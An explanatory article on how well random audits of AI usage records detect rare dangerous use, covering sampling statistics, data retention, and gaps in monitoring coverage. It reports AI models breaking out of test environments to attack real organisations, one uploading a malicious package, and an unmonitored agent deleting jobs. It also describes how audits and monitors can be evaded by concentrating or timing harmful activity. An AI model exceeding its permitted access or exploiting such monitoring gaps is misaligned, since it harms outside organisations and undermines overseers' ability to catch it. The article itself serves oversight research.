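# How well random audits detect rare or concentrated dangerous use of AI

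## What a random audit is and why rare harms are hard for it

In a random audit of AI use, an auditor randomly selects some of the records of what people and AI agents did with a model and reads them for dangerous activity, such as work towards a biological weapon or an attempt to break into a company's network. An AI agent is a model equipped with tools, so it can run code or send messages as well as write answers. The auditor may work for the company that runs the model or come from outside. Either way, the auditor leaves most records unread but wants to draw conclusions about all of them.

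The general method, called discovery sampling, is older than AI. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a paper on auditing inventories, describes the usual situation, in which auditors take a representative sample from a large stock of items and expect to find nothing wrong. A single defective item in the sample is unusual and often triggers some action. AI usage records fit this description well, since nearly all use is harmless and the audit is meant to find the exceptions.

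A random audit should select cases with a random number generator, not by asking a model to pick at random. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested AI models that were told to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, choosing at random and ignoring the content. When the requests carried no identifying number, four models together picked none of 384. A true 1% draw would do that about one time in fifty. Across 2,304 answers given without any outside source of randomness, the models chose review 78 times, and every choice matched a simple rule, such as a request number divisible by 100. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted which requests would be audited.

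### What an AI provider has on file

A record is whatever unit the auditor draws and reads. It may be one message, one session (a whole conversation or stretch of work) or one agent run. The records available depend on the product. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps abuse-monitoring logs on its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that score text for likely violations, and by default OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has separate rules for consumers. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes user-deleted chats from its storage within 30 days, but may keep chats flagged by its classifiers for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. An auditor who samples after deleted chats have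 been removed will therefore find flagged chats over-represented.

The same work can also look different from one product to another. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the API they saw only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, and had no reliable way to join them into sessions. An afternoon's work by one agent might be a single record in Claude Code and several hundred on the API. This difference matters for harm that can't be recognized from any single step, and the choice of unit affects anything an auditor counts.

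Providers also hold records of the AI agents their own staff use. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies have a second model, called a monitor, review these agents' transcripts afterward, and how people read only what it flags.

### Why read a sample

Auditors read only a sample partly because there are too many messages to read them all. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At ten seconds a message, nearly 870,000 people would each have to work an eight-hour shift to read one day's traffic. The work is also repetitive, and the content can distress the people who read it, according to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) in *Clio*, which presents an Anthropic system for studying usage in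 aggregate.

Software can read everything much more cheaply, and companies already use it to do so. But it catches only what it recognises, so somebody has to find out what it misses. OpenAI reports that its monitor for internal agents flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The most direct way to examine what the software didn't flag is to draw a random sample without regard to any flag.

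Privacy is a harder problem, because people put medical questions and business secrets into these systems, and their employers may have legal duties about who sees them. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its strongest models, even for business customers with whom it had previously agreed to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled path, for example when an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Many customers in regulated industries still found this difficult and, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own people. The resulting system keeps the records in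 storage that the customer controls and sends alerts to the customer.

A random sample is modest by these standards, because an auditor who reads one session in a thousand leaves the other 999 alone. It raises a privacy problem of its own, though, because it mostly opens the sessions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, while flagged review opens sessions that a classifier has already marked as suspicious. Under rules like Anthropic's, a random audit by human readers would probably need a permission that flagged review already has. Software could do the reading instead. The HBS AI Institute describes a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which classifiers sorted the messages and no member of the research team saw their content. That works well for learning what people commonly use a chatbot for, but finding rare harm this way depends on the classifier, whose mistakes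 then need an audit.

Some would rather tie every agent to a named person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique, verifiable identifiers so that investigators can establish which agent did what and on whose behalf. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) observes that "no anonymous agents" is already a baseline requirement in industry. But the privacy risks fall on everybody. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that such traceability makes it possible to track people across services and build sensitive profiles of their behaviour, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a medical agent whose audit trail contains intimate patient information. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reviewed such schemes in November 2025 and found it too early to tell whether they would work at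 scale.

A name attached to a session shows who is responsible for it, but not whether anything harmful happened in it. Someone or something still has to read the session. Identification is most useful after harm has been found, and sampling is one way to find it, so a provider could reasonably do both.

### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a provider logged 1,000 sessions last month, 10 of which contain the dangerous activity the auditor is looking for, and the auditor draws 100 sessions.

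| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Population (N) | All the records the audit should speak for | 1,000 sessions |
| Sampling frame | The list from which the auditor actually draws | The same 1,000, if the list is complete |
| Harmful records (D) | Records in the population that contain the activity sought | 10 sessions |
| Base rate (p) | D divided by N | 1% |
| Sample size (n) | Records drawn | 100 sessions |
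| Sampling fraction (f) | n divided by N | 10% |
| Detection probability | The chance that the audit finds at least one harmful record when D are present | About 65%, if the reviewer never errs |
| Sensitivity (s) | The chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful record that was drawn | 80%, say |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless records that a reviewer wrongly flags | 2%, say |

The 65% chance of detection surprises people because a sample of 100 contains one harmful session on average. But some samples contain two or three, and others contain none. Each harmful session has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, and all ten are left out about 35% of the time. Detection probability is the audit's statistical power, and the auditor can state it before drawing the sample. *Confidence Probability versus Detection Probability* distinguishes it from the confidence an auditor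 expresses about the whole inventory after a sample turns out clean.

Reviewers can miss harmful sessions and flag harmless ones. If they recognize only 80% of the harmful sessions they review, the probability of detection falls from 65% to about 57%. A false-positive rate of 2% produces about two false alarms among the roughly 99 harmless sessions in the sample, compared with an expected 0.8 correct alarms. Even when one session in a hundred is harmful, then, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right, and the auditor needs some way to check flags before acting on them.

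A gap in the sampling frame can do more damage than either kind of error. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 sessions belong to customers whose content no outsider may read, so the auditor samples only the other 800. If all ten harmful sessions are among the 200, the detection probability is zero, whatever the sample size. Anthropic has designed a customer-controlled system, now in public beta, that creates such a gap. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations it covers. Automated monitoring still runs on those conversations, but a human auditor at the provider cannot include them in the frame.

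### Three aims that need different samples

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling in audits of company accounts, whether a sample is large enough depends on the objective and on how efficient the design is. In an audit of AI use, the objective may be to estimate how often dangerous use occurs, to find at least one case, or to deter such use.

In a neighbouring field, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that independent auditors question researchers at AI companies about work that AI did for them, to see whether any responsible human understands it. They calculate that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of all projects would fail, but that 90 are needed for the same chance if one in twenty would fail.

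Seventeen audits are thus enough to find a common problem but too few to measure its rate well. If 4 of the 17 failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 50%, a range too wide to be much use for judging whether things got worse since last quarter. Bodkin and colleagues therefore ask for a budget large enough to track trends, with some of the audits chosen at random or spread at random across departments. Estimating the failure rate requires every record to have a known chance of selection. An auditor searching for a single case doesn't need this and can favour records that look suspicious. Bodkin and colleagues say such cues become important for early detection when failure rates are low.

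An audit that never finds anything may still deter people from misbehaving if they know it exists, can't be sure of being left out, and expect to suffer if caught. Bodkin and colleagues would tell researchers of their selection only when scheduling the meeting, with too little notice to repair a gap in understanding. They also expect the mere existence of audits to make staff more careful, and point to experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. That evidence concerns people who mean well and are tempted to be lazy, and it is much less clear how far it applies to somebody who intends harm.

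### Good at the common, blind to the rare

Anthropic studied agents using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and the margin of error on each field's share was under half a percentage point. That is precise enough to describe what agents mostly do. But if a dangerous act occurred once in a million tool calls, a sample of this size would contain one instance on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. Finding no instances would therefore not show that the act never happens.

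Random samples measure common things precisely because chance errors average out. This works for the half a million software calls in the sample, but when only one case is expected, the number found depends almost entirely on chance. Adding a few thousand records would not help noticeably. To protect privacy, the study also excluded any group of similar actions that came from too few customers. That rule is sensible for describing overall use, but it would most likely have removed the one dangerous call if the sample had included it.

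The same arithmetic applies to sessions as to tool calls. An auditor who reads 1,000 random sessions, looking for something that occurs once in a million sessions, has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing a case. Something this rare can still happen often, since one in a million of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2025 would have been 2,500 messages a day.

All these figures assume that harmful records are scattered randomly through the population. An actor can lower the odds of detection by concentrating the same amount of harmful work in fewer records, which leaves fewer to draw, or by timing it for periods the audit does not cover, which requires some ability to predict or observe the schedule. Better reviewers would not help with either, because neither depends on fooling the reviewer. The auditor has to address concentration through the sampling unit and sample size, and timing through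 the audit schedule.

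## Defining the population and estimating how rare the harm is

Before computing a sample size, an auditor needs to know N, the number of records in the population, and have a rough estimate of D, the number of those records that are harmful. N depends on which products, customers and months the audit includes, and on what counts as one record. D is harder because it is what the auditor wants to find out, so auditors usually estimate it using the base rate from an earlier search of similar records.

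Few such searches are public. Providers often publish how many violations they found, but rarely how many records they searched. In 2026 Anthropic published both numbers for two large reviews, and OpenAI gave rougher figures for a third. In all three, software searched all or nearly all of the records, so the reviews could find a handful of cases that a random sample of ordinary size would probably have missed.

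### The same incidents in two populations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs (single attempts by a model at an exercise) in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the real systems of a total of three outside organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

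Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, and all four hit the same company, whose web domain happened to match the name of the fictional target. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents, or one for every 47,000 runs. An auditor who samples runs needs the number of harmful runs. Incidents are the safer count for guessing next year's rate, because the four runs had a common cause and might well have all gone wrong together or not at all. Three incidents are also very few to estimate from. If they were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 runs to one in 230,000.

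The count also missed one incident. To move quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and it missed some that had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and they included a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In September Anthropic described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many non-cyber evaluations, training exercises and the logs of subagents, which are agents started by another agent. Anthropic first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then passed the 9.2 million that remained, just under 2%, to Claude for closer review. It ended up with the same four incidents, which involved seven runs.

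| Records searched | Harmful runs | Base rate by run | Incidents | Rate by incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs in the July scan | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million transcripts sent to the second stage | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million transcripts in the wide search | 7 | 1 in 69 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

Between the July scan and the wide search, the number of harmful runs rose by one and the base rate fell almost 3,000-fold. Presumably most of the added transcripts recorded work in which this kind of break-in was very unlikely. Each rate is correct for its own population. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about all the stored transcripts has to plan for a rate of one in 69 million. An auditor who knows beforehand that the harm requires a cyber exercise and an open connection can audit only those runs, and will find cases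 far more easily. But the conclusions then apply only to that narrower population, and the auditor has to define it correctly, which Anthropic failed to do in its July scan.

The rate of harm depends on test conditions as much as on how the population is defined. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave models internet access and removed the usual safeguards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models in late July, and in ten of those runs, about one in twelve, a model acted against real targets. An auditor who applied that rate to Anthropic's evaluations would have expected more than 11,000 harmful runs in the July scan.

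D also depends on how harm is defined. Anthropic's wide search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", so seven is the number of runs above a certain level of severity. The population may well include milder misbehaviour too. An auditor who sets a lower threshold gets a larger D and an easier audit, but learns mostly about less serious cases.

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July, a day after it began looking, but the earliest dated from April. It found the fourth in August, about seven months after it happened in January. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) takes the episode as a reason to doubt Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would notice a badly misbehaving model, because events at another company prompted the search. The Next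 Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it.

Anthropic could look back seven months because it still had the transcripts. Ordinary API traffic under a 30-day retention rule would have been deleted before anyone thought to look. An audit's population therefore includes only records that still exist, and the auditor has to draw the sample, or at least set it aside, before they expire.

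### From flagged to harmful

The cyber reviews had a clear numerator because a break-in to a real company is hard to dispute. Usually, an auditor starts with cases flagged by software and has to decide which to count.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, discloses a case of this kind. Anthropic pays contractors through outside vendors to chat with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, none of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026 passed through the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in those eleven months. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off flag logging, so nobody could later look up what the classifiers would have caught.

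To find out what had happened, Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the people had typed for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms. Of the remaining 440, roughly 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers to test a model. Staff read 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random, and all 62 of the others. They found a handful of conversations that could have harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

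So the numerator could be 1,197, 62 or zero. Using 1,197 gives one flag per 111,000 exchanges, and using 62 gives one per 2.1 million. These rates are rough because the flags are on transcripts, which can each contain many exchanges, while the denominator counts exchanges. The flagged share of transcripts must be higher, by a factor that depends on how long the conversations were.

Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. As ai.rud.is summarises its reasoning, serious help towards a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. If so, the natural record is one person's whole history of use, and N falls from 133 million exchanges to about 50,000 people. The 62 transcripts came from at most 62 people, so up to about one person in 800 would have something on file worth reading. That rate is far more manageable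 for an audit, though each record takes much longer to read.

The narrowing to 62 also relied on where transcripts came from. Setting aside people whose job was to write alarming prompts is sensible, but real intent to cause harm would be hardest to recognise among them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic concedes a malicious actor could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of the vendors before April 2026. The only human check Anthropic reported on that group was the 30 random readings. If 20 of the 378 had been harmful, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them nearly one time in five.

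OpenAI's figures have the same problem and are less detailed. In March 2026 the company described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK reports that the system had covered tens of millions of trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work) over five months. OpenAI put the coverage at 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is for rare cases such as coherent scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during red-teaming.

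A thousand alerts in "tens of millions" is a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Without a breakdown showing how many alerts came from red-teaming, an outsider can treat this only as an upper bound on the rate of real misbehaviour that the monitor detected. The zero at the top level also covers only what that one monitor detected.

### Why these are not rates of public misuse

None of these figures carries over to the public. In Anthropic's evaluations, the model was instructed to attack something, the usual safeguards were off, and the model caused the harm itself, with no malicious person involved. OpenAI's trajectories come from employees at work. The contractors most resemble ordinary users, since most of them could hold open-ended conversations. But vendors had vetted them, however loosely, and no classifiers were in place to block misuse. Vetting should make misuse rarer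 than among the public, and the lack of classifiers should make it more common, but nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

For other kinds of harm, there are estimates from public use. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, an Anthropic analysis of roughly 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential to distort a user's actions in about one in 6,000. These rates cover ways a chatbot may harm its own user. Work towards a weapon is almost certainly rarer, but its rate can't be derived from them.

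Enforcement statistics are less useful than they look for estimating how rare dangerous use is. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 but does not give the total number of accounts alongside that figure. The company also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and for use from unsupported regions, so an unknown share of the 1.45 million bans did not involve dangerous use. Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of those, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, which finds only material that has already been catalogued. A provider that improves its detection will report more cases even if its users' behavior does not change.

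Threat-intelligence reports, in which a provider describes operations it has shut down, are even less suitable for estimating a base rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes espionage, extortion and biological misuse. The company chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and writes that they "aren't typical misuse". Dividing the number of cases by the volume of traffic would therefore reflect which cases the company chose to report rather than how often misuse occurs. A case is also the wrong unit, because one case may involve many sessions and target more than 20 organisations.

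The case studies help an auditor decide what to look for and where. In one of them, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. Their activity would have been recorded under a legitimate customer's name, so an auditor who had excluded established customers from the population to save effort could not have sampled those records.

### Records missing from the list

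Anthropic's July scan covered all 141,006 runs on its list, so it had no sampling error. It still missed an incident because the transcript was not on the list. A larger sample cannot detect incidents that are missing from the sampling frame.

The auditor usually doesn't know whether the list of records being sampled is missing any, and can only roughly estimate the probability that it is. Suppose there is a one in four chance that all the harmful records are missing from the list. Then the probability of detecting harm cannot exceed 75%, however many records the auditor reads. At some point, an extra week is better spent checking the list than reading more records.

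A population definition can omit traffic by accident. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, left out the contractor platforms, which 50,000 people were using without classifiers. An auditor who sampled only flagged traffic at the time would have found nothing from the contractors, since the system wasn't recording their flags. A later review was possible because the raw transcripts survived. Anthropic writes that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

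Sometimes there is no transcript either. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff learned of the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. OpenAI's missing 0.1% is a similar gap, mostly from custom or local setups. If the company monitored 30 million trajectories, it left out around 30,000. These are also unusual by definition, so there is no reason to assume that they resemble the rest.

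Providers also deliberately exclude some traffic or sample only a fraction of it. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use covers all of some kinds of agent traffic, 25% or 5% of others, 0.2% of other tool-using API traffic and about 0.02% of everything else. The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all fell in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, by ai.rud.is's reading.

An auditor with a limited budget can reasonably sample some groups more heavily than others, provided the estimate of the base rate corrects for it. Each harmful record found should count as 1/f records, where f is the fraction of its group that was sampled. One case found in a group sampled at 25% represents about four, while one found in a group sampled at 0.2% represents about 500, with a very wide margin of error. Dividing the total cases by the total records read would understate harm in the thinly sampled groups.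 The correction works only if f is known and above zero. It therefore fails for the 0.02% group, whose coverage Anthropic describes as inconsistent, and it cannot account for traffic that has no chance of selection.

thezvi argues on similar grounds that monitoring should have no completely safe zones. Anthropic leaves out steps in which an agent uses no tools, reasoning that such steps can't do damage. thezvi would give every output some small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. A very low rate would rarely catch anything in a quiet corner of the traffic, but it would let an auditor include that corner in the population honestly, and anything it did catch would reveal an error in the assumptions.

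An auditor can check whether a sampling frame is complete by comparing it with a count kept for another purpose. Billing systems record how much text each customer sent and received, and computing clusters record how long each job ran. If the bills cover 50 million sessions and the frame has 48 million, someone should find the other two million before drawing the sample. Anthropic found its missing transcripts in a similar way, by assembling a second collection for METR.

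### Three planning rates

There is no published base rate for dangerous public use, so an auditor has to plan for a range of rates. It also helps to set D by asking how few harmful records would still be worth catching. That number may be thousands for routine fraud but only one for work towards a biological weapon. In a population of 100 million sessions, looking for a single session means planning for a rate of one in 100 million, whatever past reviews found.

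| Planning rate | Harmful records in 100 million | Nearest published figures |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten thousand | 10,000 | Anthropic's July scan, one run in 23,500; OpenAI's moderate alerts, one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 |
| One in a million | 100 | Contractor transcripts left after sorting, one per 2.1 million exchanges |
| One in a hundred million | 1 | Anthropic's wide search, one transcript in 69 million |

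A rate of one in ten thousand suits a population that the auditor has already narrowed to risky work, such as agents with network access doing security tasks. It has the best support of the three rates because the July scan counted confirmed break-ins, although it found them at less than half this rate. It is probably much too high for the gravest harms across all of a general chatbot's traffic.

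The case for one in a million is weaker than it appears in the table. The 62 contractor transcripts were only suspected misuse, and staff who read them found no clear cases. At one in a million, the 133 million exchanges would have contained about 133 harmful ones. Either the rate among contractors was lower, the flagging model missed some, or they were in transcripts that staff set aside unread. The rate is still a sensible middle case for public traffic, because the public includes people like those in Anthropic's threat report, and most public users have not been screened by a vendor's hiring process.

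A rate of one in a hundred million is close to what Anthropic counted across its 481 million transcripts. It is also compatible with finding nothing among the contractors, whose exchanges would have contained one or two harmful ones on average at that rate, and none about a quarter of the time. This is the right figure for a grave harm in a broad population where most records are unrelated to that harm.

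A provider can replace these guesses with its own data, but only for the higher rates. If reviewers made no errors, a pilot sample of 50,000 sessions would turn up five cases on average at a rate of one in ten thousand. At one in a million or one in a hundred million, it would most likely turn up none, so the provider could not use the pilot to tell those two rates apart.

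## Computing the sample size when harmful records are scattered

An auditor can calculate the sample size from a planning rate in a few steps. The first is to find the chance that the audit finds nothing, because that is easier to work out than the chance that it finds something. For now, the calculation assumes that the reviewer never errs and that the auditor draws sessions one at a time from a complete list, giving each the same chance of selection.

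### Independent draws

At a base rate of p, a randomly drawn session is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, two sessions are both harmless with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n sessions are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the sample contains at least one harmful session, so:

Detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To find the n that gives a chosen detection probability c, the auditor sets the chance of missing everything equal to 1 − c and takes logarithms:

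n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For 95% detection, the numerator of this fraction is ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and when p is small the denominator is very close to −p. The sample size is therefore about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) restates this as a rule that the auditor should examine enough items to expect three bad ones among them. A sample expected to contain one bad item will contain none 37% of the time. That chance falls to 14% when two are expected and 5% when three are. For 99% detection the auditor has to expect 4.6, which Rivest rounds up to a "Rule of Five".

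| Base rate | Sessions for 50% detection | Sessions for 95% | Sessions for 99% | Harmless sessions in the 95% sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 | 296 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2,992 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 29,953 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 299,569 |
| 1 in a million | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 2,995,728 |
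| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 300 million | 461 million | 300 million |

If harmful records become ten times rarer, the auditor has to read ten times as many records to find three harmful ones on average. Raising the chance of finding at least one from 95% to 99% increases the reading by about half, while lowering it from 95% to 50% cuts the reading by more than three quarters.

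At one minute a session, one person would need a little over six working days to read 2,995 sessions and about 27 years to read 3 million. People can therefore read the samples in the first few rows of the table. For the larger samples below, the auditor has to use software, narrow the population or accept a lower chance of detection. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling when testers probe a model with harmful requests. A random sample of 100,000 sessions would have a 63% chance of including a harmful one if one session in 100,000 is harmful, but less than a 10% chance if one in a million is.

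An auditor who can read only a fixed number of sessions can use the rule in reverse. Reading 2,000 sessions gives a 95% chance of finding a harmful one only if the rate of harmful sessions is at least 3 in 2,000, or about one in 670.

### Drawing from a finite population

The formula for independent draws allows the same session to come up twice. A real auditor sets each session aside after reading it, so every harmless session drawn leaves fewer harmless ones in the pile and makes the next draw slightly more likely to be harmful. With N sessions of which D are harmful, the exact chance of missing all of them is a product of n fractions:

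(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × (N − D − 2)/(N − 2) × …

This is the zero case of what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. A computer can try successive values of n until the product falls below 5%, but the formula gives little feel for what drives the answer. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, use a symmetry that helps. Following the D harmful sessions gives the same probability as following the n draws. The first harmful session goes unread with probability (N − n)/N, which is 1 − f. If it does, the second goes unread with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), which is slightly lower, and so on for D fractions. Treating them all as equal to the first gives a much simpler formula:

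Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^D

The true probability is never lower than this approximation, so an auditor who uses it will sample at least as many records as needed. Solving for the sampling fraction gives f = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/D).

In the earlier example, an auditor drew 100 of 1,000 sessions, and 10 of the 1,000 were harmful. The exact detection probability is 65.3%, the approximation gives 65.1%, and the formula for independent draws gives 63.4%. The methods differ more at higher detection probabilities. For a 95% chance of detection, the formula for independent draws gives a sample of 299 sessions and the approximation gives 259. Aslam and colleagues recommend a slight refinement, multiplying f by N − (D − 1)/2 instead of by N. This gives 258 sessions, about 255 of them harmless. They designed the refinement for election officials with only a pocket calculator and proved that it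 never gives too small a sample. In their tests on populations of up to 10,000, the sample was never more than one larger than necessary.

Rivest gives the example of a county with 400 voting precincts, where someone has tampered with the count in 10. The rule of three calls for a sample of 120 precincts. But an official who drew 120 times, returning each precinct to the pool, would see only about 104 different precincts because the other draws would be repeats. Drawing without replacement avoids these repeats, and the exact sample size is then 103. When the sample is a tiny part of the population, repeats are rare and the two methods give nearly the same sample size.

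Extra records that the auditor picks on suspicion should not count towards n, because counting them would overstate the detection probability if the suspicions were wrong. Aslam and colleagues apply this rule to election audits in which a losing candidate may choose some precincts. The candidate chooses first, and the auditors then draw a full random sample from the remaining precincts. An AI auditor can treat hand-picked sessions the same way.

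### Why the number of harmful records matters more than the population

The detection probability 1 − (1 − f)^D depends on the fraction of sessions audited, f, and the number of harmful sessions, D, but not on the population size N. An auditor who reads 1% of all sessions has about a 6% chance of finding at least one of six harmful sessions, whether there are ten thousand sessions in total or ten million.

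| Harmful sessions (D) | Share to read for 95% detection | Harmless sessions read if N is one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 3 | 63% | 632,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |

Aslam and colleagues use this to criticise laws that require election audits to cover a fixed percentage of precincts, such as California's 1%. A 1% audit has a 95% chance of detecting corruption only if about 300 or more precincts are corrupted. A provider's promise to review 1% of sessions has the same weakness, because such a review works well against a misuse that occurs thousands of times but would probably miss one that occurs six times.

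Nuclear inventories seem to show the opposite. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* calculates how many items Los Alamos National Laboratory has to measure when it checks its stocks. For the most sensitive category, the laboratory wants a 95% chance of finding at least one defective item if 3% are defective. It has to measure 63 items out of 100, but only 99 out of 15,000 or even ten million. Rivest compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach.

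The sample stays at 99 because the defect rate is fixed, so the number of defects grows with the stock, from 3 among 100 items to 300,000 among ten million. An auditor of AI use therefore has to consider how D would change if traffic doubled. If thousands of unconnected people misuse a chatbot, their number would probably double too, and the same sample size would do. A single group working on a weapon would still produce the same few sessions, and the auditor would have to read twice as many sessions overall to keep the same chance of finding one. The gravest harms are probably closer to this second case, so planning for them with a fixed D is safer than with a fixed rate.

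D also has to be a whole number, but a planning rate can imply a fraction. Three percent of 78 items is 2.34, and Wendelberger shows that entering 2.34 into software gives a sample of 56, which is too small. Averaging over the cases of two and three defects, weighted so that the mean is 2.34, gives 58. When the rate implies less than one defect, Wendelberger plans for one. Very rare AI misuse needs the same adjustment. At a rate of one in a hundred million, 20 million sessions would contain 0.2 harmful sessions on average, and the rule of three gives a sample of 300 million, more than the whole population. Planning for one harmful session gives a sample of 19 million, or 95% of the sessions.

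### Two real populations

Anthropic's July scan found six harmful runs among 141,006. A 1% random sample would have contained 1,410 runs. Each harmful run would have had a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all six would have been 0.99^6, or about 94%. That leaves about a 6% chance of including at least one. A 50% chance would have required sampling about 11% of the runs, or 15,400, and a 95% chance would have required 39%, or about 55,400.

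Even that sample would probably have missed at least one of the three incidents, because the chance of finding all three is about 13%. It has an 86% chance of including at least one of the four runs that attacked the same company, but only a 39% chance of including each of the other two runs. In one of those single-run incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and Anthropic later described this as the misalignment that concerned it most. An audit with a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six runs would more likely than not have missed it. Finding any one of the six would presumably have started a wider search, which is the main reason to settle for finding one.

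Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found seven harmful runs. A 1% sample would have contained 4.8 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the 1% sample of the July runs, but its chance of including a harmful run would have been only slightly higher, at 7%. For a 95% chance of including one, the auditor would have had to read 35% of the transcripts, about 167 million, and again all but two or three would have been harmless.

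At a minute each, 167 million transcripts would take one person about 1,500 working years to read. A minute is also much too short, because the runs in these incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Only software could do the reading. When D is this small, sampling cuts the work by only about two thirds, and a provider that can afford to run software on 35% of its transcripts can probably afford to run it on all of them.

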